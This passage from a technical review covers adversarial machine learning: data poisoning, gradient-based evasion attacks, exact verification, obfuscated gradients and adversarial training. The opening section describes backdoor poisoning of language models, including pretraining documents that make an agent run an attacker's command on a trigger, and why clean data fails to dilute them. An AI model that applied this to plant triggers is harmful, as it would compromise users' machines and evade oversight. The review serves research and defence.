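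The clean data has to resemble the poisons and cannot replace them. In a language-model experiment, 600 poisons produced the unwanted behaviour in 77% of responses to the trigger, but 100 poisons in a training set of the same size produced it in 7.7%. Adding clean data therefore does not reliably dilute a backdoor, and testing the poisons alone can miss it.

### Goals that the 2025 study did not test

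Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours that a trigger switches on. They did not test whether a few hundred documents could make an agent take harmful actions, or whether they could lower a model's quality on ordinary text. They also did not establish whether such backdoors survive a realistic version of the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

Later work suggests that the figure of 250 documents does not carry over to harder goals. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer even after further training on clean data. They used a language model to write the poisoned documents, again without gradient search. When the trigger was a company's name in a file path and 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, a 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at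 least once in 32 attempts on 93% of prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, one training run gave 20% at the same poison share but only 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents. That is ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, though about the same amount of text.

The damage to general quality depends on the share of poison in the training data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on partly corrupted text without a trigger. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly proportional to a power of the poison share, whose exponent changed with model size and training time. In the regression without a trigger, w is roughly proportional to the share, so the error on clean inputs, w², grows with its square. Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent is generally 2 whenever training is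 smooth enough near a well-behaved optimum. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, which they suggest is due to rare, extreme directions in the loss. In either case, a fixed number of poisons does less damage as the amount of clean data grows.

SWAAP also has no trigger, and diluting the poisons weakens it. When Hu, Sun and Zheng kept the number of poisons at 500 and increased the fine-tuning set from 5,000 transitions to 25,000, the return on the walking task recovered from 521 to 679.

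### What search adds

Search is valuable when the poison must not show the behaviour it teaches. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, attack a model that answers questions about images. The victim trains it on pairs of answers, one marked as better, and the attacker wants it to confuse one politician with another. A person checking the data could notice a wrong name in the preferred answers, so the attacker leaves every question, answer and preference correct and changes only the images, imperceptibly. Without those changes, the examples would teach the model only correct answers. Jian and Yang state the attack as a bilevel problem, replace the victim's training with a single step, and match gradients. With 2% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded in up to 98% of cases, on ordinary images without a trigger. Winter Soldier also used gradient matching because its poison could not show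 the behaviour it taught.

However, an attacker does not always need search to make a poison inconspicuous. The documents in the agent study include changelogs and forum answers that mention the command as a routine step. They worked far better than imitation chat transcripts, reaching 93% rather than 3% with the file-path trigger. The attacker could state the connection openly because a reader would have little reason to suspect it.

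Search can also help when the attacker knows the result they want but not which data would produce it. For example, it is hard to write by hand the robot movements that would make a planner fail. SWAAP's search usually did better than random targets on this problem, though not always and often not by much. Its main results required access to the victim's starting weights, as does the attack by Jian and Yang. The attackers in the two pretraining studies needed to know only that their documents would end up in the training data, and nothing about the model itself.

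## Changing an input after training: how close gradient search comes to the exact answer

An evasion attacker targets a network that is already trained, so the attacker solves only one optimisation problem and doesn't need to predict the effect of training. The problem is still nonconvex, and NP-complete in the worst case, but a solver can find the exact answer on small networks. Researchers can therefore measure how far a gradient-based search falls short of that answer.

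### Two forms of the problem

In the first form, the attacker has a fixed perturbation bound ε and looks for the change δ that raises the loss most:

maximise ℓ(w; z + δ, c) over δ, where every entry of δ lies between −ε and ε.

In the second form, the attacker looks for the smallest change that alters the answer:

minimise the size of δ, where the network gives z + δ a label other than c.

The size of δ here is its largest absolute entry. The first form leads to a network's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it classifies correctly under every allowed change. The second gives the distance from each input to the nearest mistake. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that an exact method for a fixed bound can also find this distance by repeatedly narrowing the range of bounds it tries.

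Even a perfect search for the highest loss could miss an attack that exists, because a correctly classified input can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. Suppose that on one allowed input the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and two other labels 0.30 each. It classifies this input correctly, with a loss of 0.92. If it gives the correct label 0.45 and one other label 0.55 on another allowed input, it misclassifies that input, but the loss is only 0.80. Exact solvers avoid this problem by comparing the scores of the classes directly.

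### Projected gradient search

The standard heuristic is projected gradient descent (PGD), although in this setting it climbs the loss instead of descending:

1. Start at a random point within ε of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss in the input and keep only the sign of each entry. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Return any pixel that has moved too far to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
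4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then restart from other random points. The attack succeeds if any restart fools the network.

Each step moves every pixel by the same amount, as the best attack on a linear classifier does. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used 20 such steps of size ε/4, with three random starts, to test small networks on pictures of clothing.

Consider a network with two inputs and two ReLU units:

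h₁ = max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 0.5), h₂ = max(0, −z₁ − z₂ − 0.5).

Its margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of the other, is

m = 1.2 − h₁ − h₂/2.

The network is right as long as m is positive. The original input is (0, 0), with ε = 1 and a step of 0.4.

Suppose the random start is (0.5, 0.3), where h₁ is 0.3 and the margin is 0.9. Raising either input lowers the margin, so the first step goes to (0.9, 0.7), where the margin is 0.1. The second step goes to (1.3, 1.1), which the projection moves back to (1, 1). The margin there is −0.3, so the network misclassifies the input.

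At the original input, (0, 0), both units output zero, and they still do after any small change. The gradient there is zero, so a search that starts at that point never moves. A search that starts at (−0.5, −0.3) moves in the other direction and ends at (−1, −1), where the margin is still 0.45 and no small change lowers it.

About 28% of the allowed starting points lead to the successful attack, 28% lead to the wrong corner and 44% have a zero gradient. Ten random starts would find the attack about 96% of the time. In a real network, the attacker does not know these shares, so they cannot tell how many restarts are enough.

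### Solving the problem exactly

A ReLU unit is linear on each side of its kink. Once a solver fixes the side for every unit, the network is linear, and finding the best change is an easy linear problem. In the example, the two units cannot both be active, which leaves three cases. The lowest margin is −0.3 with the first unit active, 0.45 with the second active and 1.2 with neither. The attack at (1, 1) is therefore the best possible. The smallest change that brings the margin to zero is 0.85, at (0.85, 0.85).

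Tjeng and colleagues' solver, MIPVerify, expresses the cases with integer variables. Suppose a unit has input x between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, and output y. The solver adds a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and four conditions:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third conditions make y equal 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth make y equal x. Standard software for linear problems with integer variables can then search over the switches.

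Many units need no switch. With ε = 0.2 in the example, z₁ + z₂ lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so both units stay off and the margin is 1.2 everywhere. MIPVerify first computes rough bounds like these, and spends more time on a unit only if they don't settle whether it is on or off.

With k undecided units, there can be up to 2ᵏ cases. Solvers use branch and bound to avoid checking most of them. They first replace each undecided unit with a looser linear condition, which *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes as a region below the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). For the first unit in the example, with ε = 1, this condition allows an output of up to 0.94 at x = 0, where the true output is 0. If the looser problem contains no attack, the solver can discard all its cases together. Otherwise it splits one undecided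 unit into an active and an inactive case and repeats the process on each, as *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains.

The table shows average figures from Tjeng and colleagues for networks that classify MNIST digits, with ε = 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Certified training minimises a provable upper limit on the worst-case loss.

| Network | ReLU units | Undecided units | Time per image |
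|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, trained on PGD attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer, another form of certified training | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The first two networks have the same architecture, but the second took almost 40 times as long. The network with only 500 units was the slowest. More than half of its units were undecided, and the solver could not rule out any of the wrong labels in advance.

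Exact verification can still run out of time, even on networks much smaller than current commercial models. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition, on six image classifiers from certified training, which was meant to make them easier to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per task, the tool ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks, or 5%. On one wide network the share was 14%.

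### How much the search misses

Tjeng and colleagues used their solver to check PGD on small convolutional networks, each trained for a different bound. The solver reached an answer for every MNIST test image, so time limits add no uncertainty to the exact errors in the table. The last column gives the share of successful attacks that PGD missed, counting only images that the network classified correctly before any change.

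| Bound ε | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At ε = 0.1, PGD gives a good estimate of the error. At ε = 0.4, it makes the network look almost ten percentage points more robust than it is. With a single random start, PGD nearly always succeeded when the smallest successful change was far below ε, but its success rate fell sharply as that change approached ε. Tjeng and colleagues explain that fewer starting points then lead to an attack. They also point out that someone could make a network appear robust to PGD by training it so that as many of its closest mistakes as possible lie just inside the bound.

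Marro and Lombardi made a larger comparison, using the second form of the problem. They trained three architectures on each of two data sets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, in three ways: normally, on PGD attacks, and on PGD attacks with extra steps that make verification easier. The networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 weights, and the comparison used about 2,300 test images from each data set.

For every image, they ran seven heuristic attacks (PGD, five other gradient-based attacks and random noise) and kept the smallest successful change. MIPVerify then searched for the true minimum. This main experiment, including the exact solver, took about 45,000 processor-core hours. They also repeated the heuristic attacks with faster settings, which took about eight hours on a desktop computer.

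| Data and attack settings | Average overestimate of the distance | Within one brightness level | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, strong | 4.09% | 80% | 0.992 |
| MNIST, fast | 4.65% | 78% | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10, strong | 2.21% | 98% | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10, fast | 2.04% | 99% | 0.998 |

R² measures how well a straight-line formula predicts the true distance from the distance the attacks found, and 1 is a perfect fit. Marro and Lombardi point out that a predictable overestimate does little harm, because one can correct for it. The choice of attacks mattered more than their number. On MNIST, a well-chosen pool of three reached an R² of 0.988 with the strong settings, and leaving out random noise and the simplest gradient attack made almost no difference.

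These results are compatible with the misses that Tjeng and colleagues found. If an attack overestimates every distance by 4%, it wrongly marks an image as robust at ε = 0.1 only when the true distance is between about 0.096 and 0.1. If many images lie in that range, a small error in distance causes a large error in robust accuracy. Averages can also hide large individual errors. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) compared attacks with exact solutions on 50 MNIST images, and on a few of them the attacks did much worse than the optimum.

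Heuristic attacks may not come within 5% of the exact distance on large networks. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for architectures that were reasonably accurate and that MIPVerify could solve, but their normally trained CIFAR-10 networks were only 48% to 56% accurate. They also excluded the images for which the solver did not prove an optimum, on average 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10, and the attacks may do worse on those images. Deeper networks have more kinks and probably more local maxima, and nobody can compute the exact distances needed to check whether the attacks do worse on them. None of the networks tested had a defence that interferes with gradients.

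### When a defence hides the gradient

A defence can make the gradient useless without removing the inputs that fool the network. For example, multiplying the margin of the two-unit network by 1,000 leaves every prediction the same. But the gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains the probability of the wrong class as a factor, and at (0.5, 0.3) that probability is now about e⁻⁹⁰⁰. The computer rounds it to zero, so a gradient search from this point, which used to lead to a successful attack, no longer moves.

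Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the limits each defence's designers had set for the attacker.

They distinguish three causes. Gradients can be missing or wrong because the defence contains a non-differentiable step. They can be random because the defence randomly changes the input or the network. They can also vanish or explode because the defence runs a long computation before classifying the input.

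Thermometer encoding is an example of the first cause. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding changes only when the pixel crosses a threshold, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. In the designers' own tests on CIFAR-10, a network that combined this encoding with training on attacks had an accuracy of 80% under attack at ε = 0.031, about 8 brightness levels out of 255. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by running the real network forwards but replacing the encoding with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. Training on PGD attacks without the encoding gave 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network weaker.

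For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. One defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and said that attacking the full range of random choices was computationally impossible. With averaged gradients, accuracy fell to 0%.

Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the network on the changed input, but a failed search does not prove that the input is safe, because the search may have missed an attack. Marro and Lombardi note that only a proven lower limit on the distance to the nearest attack can establish safety. In the verification competition, when two tools disagree, the one that reports a weakness must supply an input that demonstrates it. One of the competition's benchmarks contains planted attacks that PGD has difficulty finding, to catch tools that wrongly declare a network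 safe.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack failed because of a poor search rather than a robust network: a single gradient step does better than many; an attack without access to the network does better than one with full access; random sampling finds attacks that the gradient search missed; a larger bound on the change to the input does not increase success; or an attack with no effective bound fails on some inputs. The last sign appeared in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning for reading ballots. One iterative attack could change every pixel to any value, yet it left a network 16% "robust". The correct figure was 0%, because the attacker could have replaced each image with one from another class.

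A model that shows none of these signs may still not be robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every way of hiding gradients.

### Attack suites and current practice

Researchers testing their own defences used to choose the attack's step size, loss and number of restarts, so a badly tuned attack could make a defence look stronger than it was. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which removes these choices by running four attacks with fixed settings. It counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds.

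Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε and halve them when too few steps raise the loss, then continue from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss based on the ratio

(correct score − highest other score)/(highest score − third-highest score).

Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged, so this scaling does not hide the gradient. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest successful change. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients.

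Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, where the difference was 0.03 points. For 13 models, it was more than ten points lower. The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models under each attack, with ε at about 8/255.

| Model | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
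|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on PGD attacks | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Defence A | 89.5% | 0% | 0% | 35.8% | 0% | 31.4% |
| Defence B | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Defence C | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

The three gradient-based attacks agree closely on the first model. On the others, an evaluator who used only one attack could have been badly wrong. Dividing defence B's scores by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective. On defence C, FAB fooled the network on no additional images, while the random search did better than every gradient-based attack.

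For one MNIST model, AutoAttack left an accuracy of 93.96%, and a verifier had proved that the true robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. The attacks therefore overestimated it by at most 0.64 percentage points. That model came from certified training, which makes such a proof feasible, so the result is weak evidence about models that nobody can verify.

AutoAttack remains a standard test. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to rule out apparent robustness caused by hidden gradients. One quick training method in its comparison kept 43% accuracy at ε = 8 but 0% at ε = 12. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a checklist under which evaluators should also confirm that their attacks have converged and design attacks for the particular defence. AutoAttack cannot meet the last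 requirement because its settings are fixed.

Researchers also still check for the warning signs. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that more attack steps lowered its defence's accuracy and that Square Attack was weaker than the gradient-based attacks. These results are reassuring, but Popovic and colleagues' objection applies to both. A smooth search also does not show that a network is robust. Durgule found that the rise in loss and the consistency of the gradient's direction looked similar in networks with very different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the first mistake distinguished these networks better.

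Newer defences create new ways to get the gradient wrong. Some clean each input with a diffusion model, which removes noise in many small steps. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes evaluations that computed the gradients through these steps incorrectly. Evaluators then needed software that differentiates the cleaning process correctly. The review also finds no single test procedure that covers all of fixed and random defences, models that combine text and images, and AI agents.

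## Adversarial training: a defence with an attack as its inner problem

A defender can turn the gradient search against inputs into a source of training data. In adversarial training, the network learns from images that an attack has just changed to fool it. Mądry and colleagues solve their min-max problem approximately with a loop of two steps:

1. For each image in a batch, run PGD from a random start to find a change δ that raises the loss.
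2. Update the weights to lower the loss on the changed images, keeping the correct labels.

The search has to run again for every batch because an attack on the old weights may not work against the new ones. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven search steps with ε = 8, so each weight update took about eight gradient computations instead of one. They saw no benefit in starting the search from several points, since each image gets a new random start in the next epoch.

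Step 2 treats δ as fixed, although the attacker's best δ changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem explains why the defender can often ignore this change, whereas a poisoner who ignored the victim's response got a gradient of zero.

### Danskin's theorem

Let g(w, δ) be the loss on one image, and let φ(w) be its maximum over the set S of allowed changes. The theorem requires S to be compact, which for pixel changes means closed and bounded. It also requires g to be differentiable in w for every δ, with a gradient that varies continuously in w and δ together. If a single change δ* attains the maximum, then

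∇φ(w) = ∇w g(w, δ*).

The defender needs the best attack but not its derivative with respect to the weights. At the best attack, the slope of the loss is zero for any pixel inside the bound, as in the unconstrained case. A pixel at the bound normally stays there when the weights change slightly, so neither kind of pixel adds anything to the second term of the chain rule.

If several changes δ tie for the maximum, the directional derivative of φ along h is the largest value of h · ∇w g(w, δ) among them. Mądry and colleagues concluded that a step against the gradient at any one of these maximisers lowers φ. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023).

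When two attacks tie for the highest loss, a step against the gradient for one of them can raise the worst-case loss φ. Suppose attacks A and B produce the losses 5 + 2w₁ + w₂ and 5 − w₁ + w₂, which tie at w = (0, 0). The gradient for A is (2, 1), and a step of size 0.1 against it leads to (−0.2, −0.1). The loss under A falls to 4.5, but the loss under B rises to 5.1, so φ rises from 5 to 5.1. A smaller step would also raise φ. The original proof correctly shows that φ rises along the gradient, but at a kink φ can rise in the opposite direction too. Lowering w₂ alone would have reduced both losses.

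Exact ties may be rare, but a near tie has the same effect on all but tiny steps. The error would also matter less if the loss were convex in the weights, which it is not for deep networks. In the convex case, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) notes, the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient, meaning the slope of a plane that touches the graph of φ from below. Steps against subgradients approach the minimum if they shrink suitably, even if some of them raise the loss.

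Latorre and colleagues' method uses several attacks on each image to approximate the direction that lowers φ fastest. On CIFAR-10, it increased robustness faster than PGD training early in training and was more stable. However, PGD training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain.

### When the search finds the wrong attack

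Danskin's theorem requires an exact maximiser, and PGD may return only a local maximum. An exact search is impractical for large networks, and Marro and Lombardi proved that robust training as a whole is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. According to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a suboptimal attack can give the defender a useless direction or none at all. Both happen with the loss

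g(w, δ) = δ²(2 + δ(1 − w)),

where δ lies between −1 and 1. For w between 0 and 2, the loss has a local maximum at each end, with the value 3 − w at δ = 1 and 1 + w at δ = −1. The defender's best choice is w = 1, where the worst-case loss is 2. The table shows one weight update of size 0.2, starting from w = 0.

| Start of the search | Attack found | Loss under that attack | Slope in w | New w | New worst-case loss |
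|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ > 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| δ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| δ < 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | 3.2 |

In the last row, the defender sees the loss under the attack fall from 1 to 0.8 while the true worst-case loss rises. Mądry and colleagues argue that such a step still makes progress, because a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region. This step helps against an attacker confined to negative δ, but not against one who can use the whole range.

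A new random start in each epoch does not help here, because half the starts lead to each end and the updates cancel on average. If the defender runs two searches and keeps the attack with the higher loss, they find the stronger attack three times out of four, and w moves towards 1. A single start is enough only if most starts lead to attacks that are about equally damaging.

Even with exact attacks, adversarial training can fail to produce a robust model if the attacker and defender each make the best reply to the other's last move. Suppose w must stay between 0 and 2. Against δ = 1, the defender's best reply is w = 2. The attacker then switches to δ = −1, the defender moves to w = 0, and the cycle repeats, with a worst-case loss of 3 at both values of w. Small weight updates avoid these jumps and settle near w = 1. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness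 Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that alternating best replies may not converge even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium that is robust.

### Why PGD was good enough in 2017

To find out how much local maxima differ, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a few images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The maxima were about as far apart as random points within the bound, but their losses were close together, without extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find maxima with much higher loss.

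Madry et al. acknowledge that an isolated higher peak in the loss could exist, and their results show that the starting point still matters. Their MNIST network, trained for ε = 0.3, kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 PGD steps from one start, but 90.4% when the attacker could use 20 starts. With 20 starts and more steps, accuracy fell to 89.3%. Small differences in loss can decide whether the network misclassifies an image near the boundary between two classes.

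The search was good enough for training, however. The loss on attacked images fell steadily, and the best CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step attack with ε = 8, compared with 3.5% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unchanged images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

The network also had to be large enough, because small networks trained on PGD attacks could end up giving every image the same label, even though they learned the task normally without attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply when the search for attacks is inexact, but that such training works well in practice against the kind of perturbation used in training.

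### Robust accuracy today

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the RobustBench entries with the best published results from ordinary training. The table lists the top RobustBench entries.

| Test | Bound | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unchanged images | Best ordinary model, unchanged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
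| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

An early PGD-trained network classified 44.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack. The best model is substantially better but still fails on about a quarter of the images, and the newest leaderboard entry dates from 2024. Progress also depends strongly on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the leading model's accuracy under attack is only 44.78%.

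The leading models apply the method from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard et al., 2024) after adversarial training. Before each activation function, the method inserts an operation that replaces feature values close to their training average with that average. This blocks small variations that an attacker could exploit. The operation's slope is zero near the average, which could also hide gradients from an attack. AutoAttack's gradient-free random search provides a partial check of this.

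To estimate how much robustness reduces accuracy on unchanged images, Bunzel matched nearly all the robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from published sources, so differences in training methods may account for part of the gap.

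### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training takes less computation if the inner search takes only one step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this by moving every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient. When Mądry and colleagues trained their wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM attacks, it reached 95.1% accuracy against FGSM and 0.0% against PGD. Its accuracy on unchanged images was only 90.3%, so FGSM was making images easier for the network to classify.

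This failure is called catastrophic overfitting. A one-step attack uses only the slope at its starting point, so it can miss a higher loss partway along the step. Suppose δ can vary from 0 to 1 and the loss is 4δ(1 − δ). The slope at 0 is positive, so a step of length 1 leads to δ = 1, where the loss is 0. A search with steps of 0.25 stops at δ = 0.5, where the loss is 1. Training on the one-step attack does nothing to reduce the loss at δ = 0.5.

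The collapse can happen late in training. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM attacks. Its accuracy against ten-step PGD was 42.6% at the best checkpoint and 1.5% at the last. Accuracy against FGSM stayed at 94% throughout, so a defender who tested only with FGSM would not have noticed the collapse.

Fast adversarial training starts the single step at a random point and often makes it slightly longer than ε. This helps at small bounds, but robustness can still collapse at larger ones. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* compared N-FGSM, a recent one-step method, with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100 at four perturbation bounds. At the three smaller bounds, N-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack was within about one percentage point of PGD training's.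 At the largest, it fell to 0.00%, compared with 4.13% for PGD training. A correction designed to prevent the collapse raised N-FGSM's accuracy to 3.46%.

### Fast adversarial training as a bilevel problem

A one-step attack usually doesn't reach the maximum, so Danskin's theorem no longer justifies ignoring how the attack changes with the weights. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) therefore restores the term for this change, called the implicit gradient.

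They first show that the one-step attack is the exact solution of a simpler inner problem, which is to minimise

(δ − z) · s + (λ/2)‖δ − z‖²

over the allowed changes. Here z is the starting point, 1/λ is the step size, and s is the sign of the gradient of the attacker's loss, such as the negative of the training loss. A slight change in the weights leaves almost all the signs unchanged, so the attack does not move and the implicit gradient is zero. Their method, FAST-BAT, sets s to the gradient itself. The attack then varies smoothly with the weights, except when a pixel reaches its bound.

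Suppose the training loss is wδ, with w = 0.3, z = 0, λ = 1 and δ between −1 and 1. The sign step gives δ = 1 for every positive w. The gradient step gives δ = w = 0.3, so the loss after the attack is w² and its slope is 0.6. A defender who treats δ as fixed finds a slope of only 0.3, which omits the implicit gradient of 0.3. If w were above 1, δ would stay at its bound of 1 and the implicit gradient would be zero.

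For a real network, Zhang and colleagues compute this term from the mixed second derivatives of the attacker's loss, leaving out pixels at their bounds. They assume the loss has no curvature in the input because ReLU networks are roughly piecewise linear. Including the curvature raised accuracy against PGD from 48.8% to 49.1% but made training about a third slower.

The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 using a small network, with results averaged over ten runs. Each network was evaluated with AutoAttack at the perturbation bound used in training. The alignment penalty discourages the input gradient from changing direction near each image, because such changes appear abruptly when catastrophic overfitting begins.

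| Training method | Unchanged images, ε = 8 | AutoAttack, ε = 8 | Unchanged images, ε = 16 | AutoAttack, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training | 82.4% | 41.9% | 44.2% | 12.5% |
| With alignment penalty | 79.7% | 43.2% | 58.3% | 18.0% |
| Two-step PGD | 82.0% | 41.7% | 68.0% | 15.4% |
| FAST-BAT | 80.0% | 45.2% | 68.2% | 18.8% |

FAST-BAT took 61 seconds per epoch, compared with 23 for fast adversarial training alone and 75 for fast adversarial training with the alignment penalty. Each of these runs kept its most robust checkpoint. Without that precaution, fast adversarial training collapsed at bounds above 8, while FAST-BAT did not.

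The results show that FAST-BAT works better than the alternatives in this setting, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the implicit gradient. The best version of FAST-BAT takes a preliminary gradient step to choose z, so its attack has two steps. Two-step PGD also avoided the collapse, and it uses no implicit gradient. An earlier study had found otherwise, but it started its two-step attacks without a random change.

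Zhang and colleagues also give the implicit gradient very little weight. Under the chain rule, both terms would have the same learning rate, but at ε = 8 they set the rate for the implicit gradient about 200 times smaller. They do this to limit errors from estimating two related derivatives on the same batch, and report that a suitable rate helps prevent catastrophic overfitting.

Robey and colleagues object that this is not strictly a bilevel problem, because the attack depends on a random starting point as well as the weights. The objection is mainly about terminology, since averaging over the starting points gives the defender a well-defined objective. A more serious limitation is that the implicit gradient is correct only for the simplified attacker. If the defender could find the true worst-case attack, Danskin's theorem would make the implicit term unnecessary.

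### Different objectives for the attacker and the defender

Robey and colleagues question the min-max formulation. The defender wants few classification errors, but the error count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Training therefore uses cross-entropy, which, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error. Minimising this bound makes sense for the defender, because a low bound guarantees a low error, but the attacker maximises the same bound, and a high bound does not guarantee a high error.

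An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can miss an attack that exists, because a correctly classified input can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. The possible gap grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the loss on a correctly classified input can be as high as about 6.9, since the correct label can rank first with a probability barely above 1 in 1,000. The loss on a misclassified input can be as low as about 0.7, when the correct label has a probability just under one half.

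Robey and colleagues let the defender keep cross-entropy but give the attacker a different objective:

maximise (score of class j) − (score of the correct class)

over both the change δ and the wrong class j. If the maximum is positive, the attack succeeds. If not, no allowed change makes another class score higher than the correct one. Their attack, BETA, runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the change with the largest difference. BETA-AT trains the network on these changes.

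As an attack, BETA came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack on nine leading CIFAR-10 models, using 30 steps per class and no restarts. However, a targeted attack from AutoAttack did at least as well on every model with the same number of steps. The new objective is simpler, but these tests do not show that it finds attacks that existing methods miss.

In ordinary PGD training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, which is called robust overfitting. The table gives each ResNet-18's lowest accuracy across the five attacks that Robey and colleagues tried. TRADES and MART are established variants of adversarial training.

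| Training method | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Unchanged images, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 40.3% | 0.0% | 75.4% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 43.6% | 39.5% | 83.2% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 43.3% | 41.0% | 81.4% |
| MART, 10 steps | 44.8% | 41.1% | 77.2% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 44.3% | 44.1% | 85.3% |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 45.3% | 45.3% | 81.7% |

BETA-AT lost almost nothing between its best and last checkpoints, while the other methods lost 2 to 40 points. BETA-AT's advantage is small if the defender can choose the best checkpoint. *Auto-ART* also cites work showing that TRADES can hide gradients under some settings, so comparisons that include TRADES need strong attacks.

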